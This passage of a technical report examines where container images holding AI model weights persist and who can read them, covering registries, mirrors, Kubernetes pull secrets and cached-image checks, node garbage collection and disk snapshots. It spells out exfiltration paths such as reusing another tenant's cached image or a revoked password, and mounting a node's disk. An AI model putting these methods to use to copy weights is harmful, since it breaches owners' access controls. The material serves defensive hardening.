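**Backups and old versions** After the collector deletes files from the registry's disk or bucket, the weights remain in any backups of the disk and any earlier file versions the bucket keeps. These copies have separate access rules and expiry dates. Restoring the registry from a backup made before the deletion would also bring back the manifest and its tags, so people could pull the image again.

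### Replication between registries

Companies replicate images so that machines in each region can pull from a nearby registry, or so that a failure in one place does not stop deployments elsewhere. With the standard requests, replication is a pull from one registry followed by a push to another. The destination has to store the manifest byte for byte, so the image keeps its digest. A team can therefore search for a model in every registry by the same digests.

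Sharing layers saves no space across registries, because mounting works only within a single registry. A 70 GB model with replicas in three other regions takes 280 GB in total. A replication rule that covers a whole group of repositories may also copy the build cache, including the original weights.

The specification defines no request for replication and no way for one registry to pass a deletion to another. After a team deletes an image at the source, the replica remains until the replication product or a person deletes it from the destination. Even then, the layers stay on the destination's disk until its own garbage collector runs, and that collector checks only the destination's manifests. The destination may therefore keep the weights because an image that exists only there uses the same layers.

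Replication does not copy access permissions either. The manifest does not record who may read the image, so the destination applies its own accounts and permissions. Before adding a replication rule, the model's owner should find out what triggers a copy, whether the product forwards deletions, and who can pull from the destination.

The GitHub discussion also covers deliberately incomplete, or "sparse", copies, in which an operator copies the whole index of a multi-platform image but only the versions that the company's machines can run. By default, Distribution accepts an index only if every version it lists is present, but operators can relax this rule. An index in a replica is therefore weak evidence that every version it lists is there, so anyone searching for weights should check for the layer itself.

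Distribution can also serve layers through CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, to reduce the load on the registry's storage. Such networks keep copies of files close to users to speed up downloads, so they are another place to check after a deletion.

### Mirrors

A mirror needs no replication rule, because it copies an image the first time someone requests it. Distribution's *Registry as a pull through cache* explains how to set one up for Docker Hub. The mirror fetches the image from Docker Hub, stores it locally and passes it on, then serves later requests from its own storage. One pull is therefore enough to create a lasting copy of the weights, and the person who starts it may not know that the mirror exists.

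By default, Distribution's mirror sets stored content to expire after seven days, and an operator can turn expiry off by setting the time to zero. However, Distribution warns that the mirror can remove old content only if deletion is enabled, and deletion is disabled by default. If an operator configured only the address of the source, which is the minimum the guide requires, the weights would stay on the mirror indefinitely despite the seven-day limit.

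Enabling deletion makes expiry work but does not let a team remove a particular image, because a Distribution registry that acts as a mirror rejects requests to delete manifests and tags. The team has to wait for the content to expire or ask the operator to clear it from the mirror's storage. The mirror also fetches expired content again if anyone requests it while the source still has it, so a model in regular use may never be absent for long.

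After the source deletes the image, the mirror's behavior depends on whether the image is pulled by tag or by digest. For a pull by tag, the mirror first checks the source for a newer version. Distribution's guide does not cover what happens if the source no longer has the tag. A pull by digest requires no such check, so the mirror can presumably serve its stored copy for as long as it has one.

The mirror's own access rules determine who can read its copies. If the operator gives the mirror a Docker Hub account, the mirror's users can read every private image that the account can read. The Distribution project therefore tells operators to add authentication to the mirror if they want those images to stay private.

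Quay can also act as a mirror. According to Red Hat's documentation for version 3.7, it waits 14 days by default before garbage collection, and an administrator can change this period when setting up the mirror.

### Copies for disconnected sites and customers

Some factories, government networks and customers' data centres have no connection to the registry where a company publishes its images. They need complete copies in their own registries, so someone transfers the images through a controlled link or on a physical disk. The company cannot delete these copies remotely and may not know whether they still exist.

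The image format once let publishers mark a layer as non-distributable. Clients were then supposed to leave the layer out when uploading an image to another registry, and to download it from the original distributor instead. This could in principle have kept weights in one place, but the Open Container Initiative has deprecated such layers, partly because they do not work on networks cut off from the outside. The mark also could not stop someone who had downloaded the layer from copying it, because it was only an instruction to clients.

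Removing an image from a disconnected site takes separate work. Red Hat's oc-mirror tool copies images to such sites, and the ticket *As a user I want to be able to use oc-mirror* is a request for a way to deliberately delete unwanted images from the remote registry. It also includes a task to find out why Distribution's garbage collector was deleting all untagged images. Someone at the site has to delete the manifest and run the collector, and the company that supplied the model usually has to rely on that person's word that this was done.

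The table shows what happens as one image is deleted at the source. In this example, the registry allows deletion, nobody has deleted the weights blob separately, and no other manifest lists it. The last column is for a Distribution mirror that already holds the image.

| Last step completed at the source | Pull by tag | Pull by manifest digest | Download of the weights layer by its digest | Weights on the source's disk | Weights on the mirror |
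|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag deleted | fails | works | works | present | present until they expire there |
| Manifest deleted | fails | fails | can still work | present | present until they expire there |
| Garbage collected | fails | fails | fails | gone | present until they expire there |

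## Who may pull an image, and when a cached copy skips the check

A private registry sends an image only to clients with permission to read it. Once a node has a copy, other pods on that node can use it without contacting the registry, so the kubelet has to control which pods may use the copy. For about ten years, it did not check their permission. Current versions of Kubernetes check by default, but with exceptions large enough to matter for model weights.

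### How a node pulls a private image

When Kubernetes assigns a pod to a node, the kubelet gathers any credentials that could work for the pod's image. They can come from pull secrets named in the pod's definition, a configuration file on the node, or a plugin that the kubelet runs. Kubernetes' *Images* explains that if several credentials match the image's address, the kubelet tries them in turn. The kubelet passes the credentials to the container runtime, which contacts the registry.

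Most registries exchange the credential for a token:

1. The runtime requests the manifest without a credential. The registry refuses, and its reply gives the address of a token server and the access the runtime needs, such as permission to pull from the repository team-a/model.
2. The runtime sends the username and password to the token server, which checks the account's permissions and returns a short-lived token for that repository.
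3. The runtime requests the manifest again with the token, then downloads the layers it does not already have.

A thief who steals the token can read one repository for a short time. The username and password are far more useful to a thief, who can use them to request a token for any repository the account can read.

### What a pull secret contains and who can read it

A pull secret is a Kubernetes Secret, the type of object in which a cluster keeps passwords and keys. It contains a document with a registry's address and a username and password encoded in base64. Base64 represents bytes as printable characters without using a key, so anyone can decode it. For example, the username "puller" and password "s3cret" become cHVsbGVyOnMzY3JldA==, which a standard command can decode. Kubernetes encodes the whole document in base64 again, which adds no protection.

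Operators can also have the cluster encrypt Secrets in its database. This helps if someone steals the database or a backup of it, but Kubernetes still decrypts a Secret for every user with permission to read it.

Those permissions usually apply to a namespace, a named part of a cluster that often belongs to one team or customer. Anyone who may get or list Secrets in a namespace can read its pull secrets. Anyone who may create pods there can read them too, because a pod can mount any Secret in its namespace as a file and print it. The kubelet receives the Secrets its pods use, so a node administrator can also obtain them.

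A pod can use only the pull secrets in its own namespace, so operators must copy the secret into every namespace that runs private images. They can attach the secret to a service account, the identity a pod runs under, and Kubernetes then adds it to each new pod with that identity. This saves editing every pod definition, but the people who deploy those pods may not realise they are using a registry password.

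A cluster often uses a single read-only account to pull every model in a registry, because this is easier than giving a narrower account new permissions whenever a team adds a model. If a company has 40 private models and 25 namespaces, it ends up with 25 copies of a password that gives access to all 40 models. Until the company changes the password, anyone who reads one of the copies can download the models from any machine that can reach the registry.

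Kubernetes lets operators tie a credential to a path, such as my-registry.example/images, instead of the whole registry. The path only determines which images the kubelet tries to pull with that credential. If the credential's account can read the whole registry, anyone who copies the password can too.

When several tenants (teams or customers that should not see each other's data) share a cluster, Kubernetes recommends giving each tenant its own registry credential and copying it to all of that tenant's namespaces. A leaked credential then exposes only one tenant's models, if the registry limits each account to its own repositories.

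### Node credentials and service-account tokens

Cloud providers can avoid pull secrets by giving each machine an identity. The kubelet runs a plugin, called a credential provider, that uses this identity to get a short-lived registry password. Kubernetes used to have built-in code to do this for Amazon, Google and Microsoft registries, but removed it in version 1.26, and operators now install plugins.

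Node credentials leave no long-lived password in the cluster for people to copy, but every pod on the node shares them. If the node's identity may read a model's image, anyone who can create a pod and knows the image's name can have the node pull it. That is acceptable when the company wants to hide its models only from outsiders, but it does not stop one tenant from pulling another's models.

A newer Kubernetes option, proposed in *KEP-4412* (2024), gives each workload its own access to the registry without a stored password. Kubernetes (2025) pointed out that this helps organisations whose security policies forbid persistent credentials in the cluster. The kubelet requests a token for the pod's service account and gives it to the credential provider, which exchanges it for registry credentials because the kubelet cannot send the token to the registry itself. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet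 Configuration (v1)*, the token is tied to the pod that needs the image.

The cluster's administrator decides which audiences, or intended recipients, the kubelet may request tokens for. The administrator also chooses whether the kubelet caches the resulting registry credentials for one token or for all pods with the same service account. Sharing credentials across pods requires fewer token exchanges and suits registries that give all those pods the same access.

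A team could then run its 16-bit model under one service account and its public demo under another, and let only the first read the repository with the original weights. The registry's plugin must support this. JFrog's *Level Up Your Container Security* (2025) describes such a plugin for the company's Artifactory registry on the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Kubernetes lists the feature as beta and on by default since version 1.34, and it was still in beta in 1.37.

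### The cached-image gap

These credentials control downloads from the registry. The imagePullPolicy setting in the pod's definition determines whether the kubelet contacts the registry, and it has three values. With IfNotPresent, the kubelet pulls an image only if the node does not have it. With Never, it uses the node's copy and fails if there is none. With Always, it has the runtime contact the registry each time a container starts, although the runtime downloads only missing layers.

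Kubernetes developers illustrate the problem with two pods. The kubelet uses pod A's pull secret to pull a private image. Pod B, in another namespace, is then assigned to the same node and names the same image with the policy IfNotPresent and no secret. Because the image is already on the node, an older kubelet starts pod B with it. Users had reported this behavior more than ten years before the project began to fix it in version 1.33.

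A cached image with model weights baked in gives pod B access to the model, whereas a web server image only lets it run another team's program. If the image includes a shell, pod B's owner can replace the start command with one that copies the weights elsewhere. If it has no shell, the owner can mount the image as a volume in a container that has one. The registry's log would contain no record of this, because the node never contacted the registry for pod B.

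The attacker needs permission to create pods, the image's name, and a way to run a pod on a node that has the image. Getting onto such a node is fairly easy, since a pod's definition can request a particular node and large models run only on the cluster's few GPU machines. With the pull policy set to Never, a failed attempt would also leave no trace at the registry.

Kubernetes defaults to IfNotPresent for any image with a digest or a tag other than "latest", and to Always for images with the tag "latest" or no tag or digest. Kubernetes advises against using "latest" in production, so teams that follow this advice get IfNotPresent, which can let a cached copy skip the check, unless they set another policy. Kubernetes sets the default when someone creates the object and does not update it if the image's tag later changes.

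A model's owner cannot stop other pods from using a cached copy without the check by setting Always on the model's own pods, because the policy is set on the pod that requests the image and an attacker can set IfNotPresent. Before the fix, the remedy was to turn on AlwaysPullImages, which sets every new pod to Always. It is an admission controller, a component that checks or changes requests to the cluster. Kubernetes still recommends it if some images need stricter access control or if tenants share a cluster.

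For clusters with a few sensitive images, the same guidance suggests moving sensitive data from the image into a Secret. That works for passwords but not for weights, because a Secret can hold at most 1 MiB.

### How the kubelet checks cached images

Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021) is the design document for a fix that stops pods from using cached images without a credential check. The kubelet records which credentials have successfully pulled each image. A pod can use the copy on the node if it presents one of those credentials. Otherwise the kubelet checks with the registry.

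The kubelet keeps its records as small files in a directory called image_manager, usually under /var/lib/kubelet. Before each pull, it writes a pull-intent record with the image's name. If the pull succeeds, it writes a pulled record and removes the intent. If the pull fails, it removes the intent once any other pods pulling the same image have finished.

The intent record covers the case where the kubelet crashes during a pull and the runtime finishes the download without it. Without the record, the restarted kubelet might treat the image as one that an administrator had preloaded. The record shows that the kubelet started the pull, so the kubelet creates a pulled record with no credentials and checks the next pod's access.

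A pulled record identifies an image by its content. For each name under which the kubelet has pulled the image, the record lists the credentials that worked. For a pull secret, the kubelet records the Secret's namespace, name and unique ID, along with a SHA-256 hash of the credential, so the record does not contain the password itself. If the image needed no credential, or the kubelet pulled it with the node's shared credentials, the kubelet sets a flag that lets every pod on the node use the image.

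When another pod requests the image, the kubelet compares the pod's credentials with the record and allows access if either the hash or the Secret's identity matches. Matching the hash lets two namespaces with copies of the same password share the image, and matching the Secret lets a pod keep its access after someone changes the password. Either way, the kubelet adds the new combination to the record, unless the image already has more than 100 entries.

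Under IfNotPresent, if no record matches the pod's credentials, the kubelet uses them to start a pull. The layers are already on the node, so the runtime fetches only the manifest, which is a few kilobytes. If the registry allows the pull, the pod starts and the kubelet records the credential. Under Never, a pod without a matching record fails because the kubelet does not contact the registry. The kubelet treats any record it cannot read as missing.

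Each version of a model has its own record, so a credential that pulled version 3 does not automatically give access to a copy of version 4 that another tenant has pulled to the node.

Administrators choose among four policies:

| Policy | What the kubelet lets any pod on the node use without a check |
|---|---|
| NeverVerify | every image on the node, as before the fix |
| NeverVerifyPreloadedImages (default) | images that something other than the kubelet put on the node |
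| NeverVerifyAllowlistedImages | preloaded images on the administrator's list |
| AlwaysVerify | none |

The list can contain an image name, a path or a whole registry, but not an individual tag, so exempting one version of a model exempts all preloaded versions of it. Only the pull policy Always makes the node contact the registry for every pod, because even AlwaysVerify accepts a recorded credential, as the default does.

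Kubernetes introduced the check as an optional alpha feature in version 1.33, then made it beta and turned it on by default in version 1.35, released in December 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). It is not yet stable. It was not among the features that became stable in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026), and Bisi (2026), in *Kubernetes Security*, found changes in progress for version 1.38, due on 16 December 2026, but no change of stage. The project supports its three latest releases, so every supported version now has the check on by default. Clusters on version 1.33 or 1.34 have it only if an administrator turned it on, and earlier versions do not include it.

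### Two tenants on one node

Suppose the kubelet has used tenant A's credential to pull an image containing A's private model to a node. Tenant B then starts a pod on that node and names A's image. Before the fix, B's pod would start under both IfNotPresent and Never, whatever credential it presented. The table shows the results with the check on and the default policy in use.

| What B's pod presents | IfNotPresent | Never | Always |
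|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | registry refuses | kubelet refuses | registry refuses |
| B's own credential, without access to A's repository | registry refuses | kubelet refuses | registry refuses |
| B's own credential, with access to A's repository | starts after a manifest check | kubelet refuses | starts after a manifest check |
| A copy of A's credential | starts without contacting the registry | starts without contacting the registry | starts after a manifest check |
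| A copy of A's credential, which the registry has since revoked | starts without contacting the registry | starts without contacting the registry | registry refuses |

In the third row, B has permission to read the model, but the kubelet can't confirm this under the `Never` pull policy. If B first starts a pod with `IfNotPresent`, the kubelet records B's credential, and later pods with `Never` can use the image too.

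The first two rows show the attack the check was designed to stop. If all tenants use the same registry password, B's pod always falls in the fourth row, so the check separates only tenants with different credentials.

### What the check leaves open

Node-wide credentials may be the most important exception in cloud clusters. If a node used them to pull the model, the kubelet is designed to let every pod on that node use the cached copy. Turning on AlwaysPullImages would not help much, because the node would present the same valid credential for the attacker's pod. Tenants then need either separate nodes with different identities or service-account tokens.

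The flag for images that need no credential can also stay set after the image starts to need one. If someone makes a model's repository public by mistake for an hour, and a pod pulls the image without a credential, then under the design the kubelet would still let all pods on that node use the image after the repository became private again.

By default, preloaded images, meaning those the kubelet did not pull itself, are exempt from the credential check. If an administrator imports an image directly into the runtime, or starts the node from a disk that already contains it, any pod on that node can use it. Operators of large models have good reason to preload images, as the next section explains. AlwaysVerify removes this exemption, but every pod then needs a working credential.

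Images that the kubelet pulled while the check was off also count as preloaded, because it kept no records of them. If an administrator upgrades a node from version 1.34 to 1.35 without removing its cached images, the models in them can remain available to every pod. Kubernetes advises removing images that should not be exempt before turning the check on. If someone deletes the directory of records, perhaps to fix a start-up problem, the kubelet treats every image on the node as preloaded after it restarts, which could expose every model there.

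A credential that has worked once continues to be accepted for that copy of the image. The design document leaves expiry to future work and recommends the `Always` pull policy for users who are concerned about expiry. A reboot does not force a new check, because the records survive it.

The check is part of the kubelet and does not restrict anyone with root access to the node. An administrator can read the unpacked weights in the runtime's directory or start a container directly through the runtime. A pod that can read the node's whole disk can also read the weights.

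### Whether pods now depend on the registry

Many teams chose IfNotPresent so that pods could restart while the registry was down. With the new check, a pod cannot start during an outage if it presents a credential that the kubelet has not seen with the image, even though all 14 GB of weights are on the node. According to the design document, this failure will be common and is a drawback of the feature.

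The credential check is a small burden for a typical model server. All its replicas use the same pull secret, so after the first pull on a node, later pods there start without the registry. A new node needs the registry anyway to download the weights. Under the default policy, the node does not recheck preloaded images or images pulled with its shared credentials. A registry outage therefore mainly affects pods that present a new, unchecked credential for an image already on the node.

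Clusters that use AlwaysPullImages need the registry for every container start, including restarts after a crash. If they switch to IfNotPresent with the new check on, they need it much less often, but they can no longer cut off a revoked credential immediately.

An upgrade can cause more trouble than an outage. *Kubernetes 1.35* (Jiménez Cerrada and Grasso, 2025) warns that some pods will fail to start and that pulls will increase. Some of these pods never had a working credential and relied on another pod to pull the image first. The paper suggests temporarily turning the check off, or setting the policy to NeverVerify, while teams add the missing credentials. NeverVerify is the better choice because the kubelet continues to record pulls, so images pulled in the meantime will not count as preloaded when the administrator tightens the policy again.

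The kubelet's metrics count how often a pod requests an image that is already on the node but must still be pulled. The design document lists a rate above 90% of requests as a warning sign that either the records are not working or the pods rarely share credentials. It recommends sharing similar credentials among images. This is risky for weights, because one stolen credential could then give access to several models. Sharing a credential only among the replicas of a single model is safer, though it causes more rechecks.

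A cluster can also use both methods. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has had a stable way to change pod definitions by rule without running a separate service. An administrator could write a rule that sets the pull policy to Always for any pod that names an image from the model repositories. The rule would also apply to an attacker's pod, because it depends on the image, not the requester. Only the model servers would then need to reach the registry at every start.

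### What revoking a credential does to copies on nodes

When a company revokes a credential at the registry, nobody can use it to obtain new tokens, and tokens already issued soon expire, but the images on the nodes do not change. Running containers keep reading the weights, and the kubelet keeps accepting the credential for cached copies because it does not recheck it with the registry.

Someone who has kept the old password can put it in a new Secret. The hash would match the record, so the kubelet would let that person's pod use the cached model under IfNotPresent or Never, although the registry would refuse the password. A former contractor with access to the cluster could copy a model this way after losing access to the registry.

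According to the design document, changing the password inside an existing Secret does not force a recheck either, because the Secret's identity still matches. But the current Kubernetes documentation says that rotated credentials require a new pull. An administrator who relies on either behavior should test it on the version in use. A Secret that is deleted and recreated gets a new unique ID, and if its password is also new, neither the ID nor the hash will match.

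| Action | New downloads from the registry | New pods using a cached copy under IfNotPresent |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential at the registry | stop when issued tokens expire | start if they present the old credential |
| Revoke it and put a new one in the same Secret | require the new credential | by the design document, start with either |
| Delete the Secret but leave the account active | continue for anyone who kept the password | start if they present another copy of the credential |
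| Revoke it and turn on AlwaysPullImages | stop when issued tokens expire | become subject to Always, so the registry refuses the old credential |

The last row assumes that the pod has no other working credential, including one from the node. AlwaysPullImages also does not change existing pods, so their containers can restart from the cached copy until someone replaces the pods.

Service-account tokens make revocation easier because the kubelet records the account's namespace, name and unique ID. According to Kubernetes, administrators can delete and recreate the account, which changes the ID and makes the kubelet check with the registry for the next pod. The registry's permissions have to change too, because if they refer to the account by name, the new account may get the same access as the old one.

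After any of these actions, the weights stay on the node until someone deletes the image or the kubelet's garbage collection removes it. The kubelet then also removes its record of the credentials.

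## How image layers stay on serving nodes

By default, the kubelet deletes unused images only when the node's disk is nearly full, so on a large disk a model can remain for months after the last pod that used it has stopped.

### What a pull leaves on disk

containerd's *Content Flow* traces an image of the Redis database from the registry to a running container. containerd first downloads the image to its content store, a directory arranged much like a registry's storage, in which each object is a file with its digest as the file name. The Redis image has six layers, so the pull adds nine files: the six compressed layers, a config, a manifest and an index.

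A program cannot run from compressed archives, so containerd then unpacks each layer into a snapshot, a directory of ordinary files. The Redis image gets six read-only snapshots. When a container starts, containerd adds a writable snapshot on top for files the container creates or changes. If a model server converts its weights to another format and saves the result in the container's own file system, that extra copy goes into the writable snapshot and stays there until the kubelet removes the container.

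Both directories are under /var/lib/containerd on a standard Linux installation.

| | Content store | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | io.containerd.content.v1.content/blobs/sha256 | io.containerd.snapshotter.v1.overlayfs/snapshots |
| Form of the weights | compressed tar archive | ordinary file, such as model.safetensors |
| Name on disk | the layer's digest, as in the registry | a numbered directory |
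| What a reader has to do | decompress and extract the archive | copy the file |

The compressed blob is easier to trace than the unpacked weights because its name is the digest that the registry uses, and containerd labels it with the repository it came from. Searching the disk for that digest finds the blob but misses the unpacked weights, because the snapshot directories have only numbers for names.

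Files that a later build step deleted also reach the node. There, containerd unpacks every layer into its own directory, so in the earlier three-step example, each node that serves the 8-bit model also stores the 140 GB of 16-bit originals as ordinary files. An administrator can copy them without first extracting a layer.

containerd has a setting, discard_unpacked_layers, that lets it remove compressed layers once it has unpacked them. According to containerd's *CRI Plugin Config Guide*, the setting is off by default. The pull method that containerd has used by default since version 2.1 does not support it, so if an operator turns it on, containerd goes back to the older method and logs a warning. Bottlerocket's *container runtime plugins* lists a separate setting of the same name for one of the pull modes in Bottlerocket, a Linux system from AWS for running containers. An operator who changes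 only the general setting may therefore miss the one that applies.

Docker can also store each layer twice. Its older storage drivers kept only the unpacked layers, but Docker warns that its newer containerd-based store keeps the compressed layers too and needs more disk space. Discarding the compressed layers saves that space but does little to keep the weights confidential, because the unpacked copy is easier to steal.

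In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) pulled test models of up to 140 GB onto a node and found that containerd's storage grew by about the size of the model, not twice that. The test files were mostly random data, which does not compress, so a second copy would have shown up clearly. Kliukovkin does not say whether the test cluster discarded compressed layers, though that would explain the result. The remaining copy survived pod restarts, which is why later starts on the node took seconds when the first had taken over an hour.

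CRI-O, the other common runtime, normally keeps only the unpacked layers, as regular files under /var/lib/containers/storage. Red Hat's *image garbage collection in openshift* explains that nodes in OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes platform, remove unused images when disk use reaches a configured percentage.

### When the kubelet deletes an image

Teams usually run a model server through a Deployment, a Kubernetes object that keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that deleting such an object also deletes the objects that belong to it, including its pods, by default. The kubelet then removes the pods' containers. The image does not belong to the Deployment, so its compressed blob and unpacked snapshots stay on the node, and the image counts as unused.

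The kubelet looks for unused images every five minutes. Four settings determine which of them it deletes, and Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)* gives their current defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 85% of the disk | above this level, the kubelet starts deleting unused images |
| Low threshold | 80% of the disk | the kubelet stops once usage is down to this level |
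| Minimum age | 2 minutes | the kubelet leaves newer images alone |
| Maximum age | 0, which turns it off | if set, the kubelet deletes images that have gone unused for longer, however empty the disk is |

The kubelet deletes no images while the disk is less than 85% full and no maximum image age is set. When it does delete images, it starts with the one that has gone unused the longest.

The maximum age is the most useful of these settings for confidential weights, because only it limits how long an unused copy can stay on the node. Kubernetes' *KEP-4210* proposed it because unused images otherwise "needlessly occupy disk space" until the disk fills up. The feature is now stable but still off by default. With a maximum age of 168 hours (seven days), the kubelet should delete a retired model about a week after its last use. However, the kubelet resets every image's unused time when it restarts.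 If an operator restarts it every five days, for example to apply configuration changes, the seven-day limit never takes effect.

The kubelet does not delete images that a container is using or that the runtime has marked as pinned. By default, containerd pins only the pause image, which Kubernetes runs as a small helper container in every pod. If an operator pins a model's image to guarantee fast restarts, the weights stay on the node after the model is retired, until someone removes the pin.

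The kubelet deletes an image by asking the runtime to remove it. According to containerd's *Garbage Collection*, containerd then deletes only blobs and snapshots that no image, container or lease still refers to. As in a registry, a weights layer therefore stays while another image uses it. A lease is a hold that a program places on data it may need later. containerd's client library creates leases that expire after 24 hours by default, but a program can create one that never expires. An import script that leaves such a lease behind could keep the weights on disk after the image no longer appears in any list.

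A retired model's image can also return to a node after it has been deleted. Doubleword offers an hourly job that pulls chosen models onto every worker node, and this job would fetch the deleted image again if it were still on the job's list.

### How long a retired model stays

In this example, a node has a 3,840 GB disk that holds 100 GB of other data. Every week, a team releases a new model and deletes the old deployment. Each image needs 140 GB of disk. We first assume that containerd discards the compressed layers, and we ignore the temporary space that a pull needs.

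The high threshold is 3,264 GB and the low threshold 3,072 GB. With 22 images, the disk holds 3,180 GB and the kubelet deletes nothing. The 23rd image brings the total to 3,320 GB, so collection starts. Deleting the oldest image leaves 3,180 GB, which is still above the low threshold, so the kubelet deletes the next one and stops at 3,040 GB.

The first model went out of use in week 2, but its image stays on the node until week 23, 21 weeks (nearly five months) later. The kubelet then deletes two images every second week, so later models stay for 20 or 21 weeks after they go out of use. An intruder who reached the node at the end of week 22 would find the current model and 21 earlier ones.

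If containerd keeps the compressed layers as well, each model takes up more space and the disk fills sooner. The extra space depends on how well the weights compress. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *The Lazy Pod That Lies*, a paper on lazy pulling, that gzip reduced the 16-bit weights of Mistral-7B, an open language model, by 21.9%.

| What the node keeps | Space per model | Collection starts with | Disk use then | After deleting two images | Longest stay after retirement |
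|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked files only | 140 GB | 23rd image | 3,320 GB | 3,040 GB | 21 weeks |
| Both, with 21.9% compression | 249 GB | 13th image | 3,341 GB | 2,843 GB | 11 weeks |
| Both, without compression | 280 GB | 12th image | 3,460 GB | 2,900 GB | 10 weeks |

Keeping both forms doubles the number of copies of each model but roughly halves the time they stay.

On many nodes, the kubelet deletes far more than two images, because a separate mechanism, described in Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, usually acts first. It protects nodes that are running out of memory or disk space. The kubelet checks every ten seconds instead of every five minutes, and by default it acts when less than 15% of the disk that holds images is free (when the disk is 85% full). It deletes all unused images and, if that does not free enough space, starts stopping pods.

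In *how kubelet garbage collection fails*, the blogger mienxiu shows the difference with a small test. Creating a 500 MB file on a node with a 9.7 GB disk raised disk use from 82% to 87%. Within seconds the kubelet deleted every unused image, and disk use fell to 76%, well below the low threshold. According to the kubelet's log, the eviction mechanism was responsible.

In the weekly example, this mechanism would delete all 22 retired models in week 23. The disk would then fill again until the next clearance in week 45. The longest stay is still 21 weeks, although a model that the team retires just before a clearance is deleted almost at once.

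An operator can easily turn off the disk threshold for eviction by accident. If they change any eviction threshold, such as the one for memory, Kubernetes sets the ones they left out to zero, unless another setting makes it keep their defaults. Kubernetes then relies on the regular five-minute collection to delete images, which in the example removes two at a time.

Small models can stay on a node much longer than large ones. At 14 GB per image, the same disk can hold more than 220 models, or over four years of weekly releases. Few cloud nodes last that long, since clusters that scale with demand may replace them within days. Long retention is mostly a problem on GPU servers that a company owns or rents for years, which also tend to have the largest disks.

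### Caches that lazy pulling adds

Lazy pulling starts a container before its whole image has arrived, so large models start sooner. In the August 2026 paper, Kliukovkin tested two systems that add lazy pulling to containerd. eStargz repackages each layer with a table of contents, so a node can request pieces of the layer from the registry. SOCI, from AWS, leaves the image unchanged and stores a separate index beside it. With both systems, a program on the node presents the image to the container as a file system and saves fetched pieces to a disk cache shared by all lazily pulled images on the node.

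A server that loads all its weights at start-up puts the full model on the node's disk, even when SOCI or eStargz pulls the image lazily. For a 14 GB model, SOCI downloaded about 15.8 GB, at least the whole image, before the pod was ready. eStargz downloaded almost nothing before that point, but about 15 GB once the test read all the model's files. eStargz leaves less on the disk only if the server never reads some of the files, for example because the image contains several models and the server needs just one.

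SOCI's data stayed on disk after the usual clean-up. Before each run meant to start without cached data, Kliukovkin removed the images with the prune option of crictl, a command-line tool for container runtimes, and emptied the lazy-pulling program's own cache directories. A check on network traffic then showed that some SOCI runs were not downloading the whole image. The rest came from containerd's content store and a separate SOCI blob cache, neither of which the clean-up had cleared. An administrator who removed a model the same way could see an empty image list while the weights were still on disk.

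Kliukovkin found the remaining data while checking the measurements and did not set out to study retention. The tests used one version of SOCI (0.15.0) on a single-node cluster, and the paper does not report how long the data would have stayed. Even so, the finding shows that an empty image list does not prove deletion on nodes that use SOCI.

eStargz does clear a layer from its cache when someone removes the image, but Kliukovkin found no other automatic clean-up. From the source code of version 0.18.2, the paper concludes that no setting supplied with eStargz limits the size of the cache on disk. Two settings look like limits, but they apply to entries in memory and to open files.

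The kubelet may not detect that the lazy-pulling cache is filling up. It monitors only the file systems that hold images, containers and its own data, and operators often put the cache on a separate volume. In the tests, such a volume filled completely while the kubelet reported no shortage of disk space.

This could prevent the clean-up in the weekly example. Each new model would add little data to the disk that the kubelet monitors, so usage might never reach 85%. The kubelet would then never remove the old images, and eStargz would never clear their layers. Setting a maximum age should still work, because it does not depend on disk use.

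Without such a limit, operators may discover the old weights only when something breaks. When Kliukovkin read a 140 GB model through a 92 GB cache volume, between 67% and 94% of its files became unreadable, depending on how much data from other images was already in the volume. The pod still counted as healthy. In a separate trial, deleting other images' cached data made an unreadable file readable without a restart.

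### Node disk images that already contain the model

Some teams avoid pulling the container image by creating new nodes from a disk that already contains it, which AWS suggests when nodes are slow to start. To prepare the disk, an engineer starts a machine, pulls the model's image onto it and saves a copy of the whole disk. Every machine that starts from this copy has the weights before it joins the cluster, even if it never serves the model.

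If the cluster grows to 50 nodes, it will hold 50 unpacked copies of the model, another 50 compressed copies if containerd keeps them, and any copies in the saved disk itself. The registry may have logged only one pull for all of them.

The kubelet's garbage collection may delete the model from a node, but it cannot delete it from the saved disk, so the next node that starts from that disk has the weights again. To keep the weights off new nodes, the team has to prepare a new disk without the model, switch the cluster to it and delete the old one. There may be more than one old disk or snapshot to delete, because teams often keep several earlier versions in case they need to go back, and cloud providers let customers copy disk snapshots to other regions or share them with other accounts.

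Saving the disk of a node already in service is riskier than starting with a fresh machine, because it copies everything in the node's image cache. In the weekly example, that could include 21 retired models and possibly models from other teams that used the node.

A saved disk also has different access rules from the registry. Anyone whose cloud account can create a disk from the snapshot can attach that disk to their own machine and read the weights as administrator. They don't need a registry password or Kubernetes permissions. Encrypting the snapshot helps only if some of these people can't use the key.

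### Who can read the copies on a node

An ordinary container can access only its own file system, and the runtime's directories normally belong to root, the Linux administrator account. A pod therefore usually cannot open another team's model files. The following kinds of access bypass that separation without requiring a registry credential or leaving an entry in the registry's log.

| Access | How it leads to the weights |
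|---|---|
| Root on the node | copy the file from the snapshot directory |
| A privileged pod, which runs with nearly all the powers of root on the node | mount the node's disk, because containerd by default gives privileged containers the node's devices |
| A pod that mounts a host folder containing the runtime's storage | read the files through the mount, usually as root inside the container |
| The runtime's socket, the file through which the kubelet sends it commands | export the image, or start a container from it |

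A read-only mount of the host folder is enough, since a thief only needs to copy the weights.

Many clusters give this kind of access to monitoring agents, security scanners and storage drivers, which run on every node. An intruder who takes over one of these programs can collect every model that any node has cached, including retired ones. Operators can reduce the risk by mounting only the folders a program needs. A log collector, for example, needs the log folder but not the whole disk.

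People allowed to create pods can often give themselves the same access by defining a pod that is privileged or mounts a host folder. Kubernetes has built-in security rules that forbid both, but an administrator has to apply them to the namespace. Anyone allowed to run commands inside the serving pod can reach the weights even more easily, because they are ordinary files there too.

A node that holds a particular model is also easy to find. According to Kubernetes, each node's status lists the names of up to 50 of its images by default, and anyone allowed to read node objects in the cluster can search these lists for the model.

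Deleting the files does not erase the disk, so someone who later gets hold of it may be able to recover the weights until other data overwrites them.

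## What has been found in exposed registries and images

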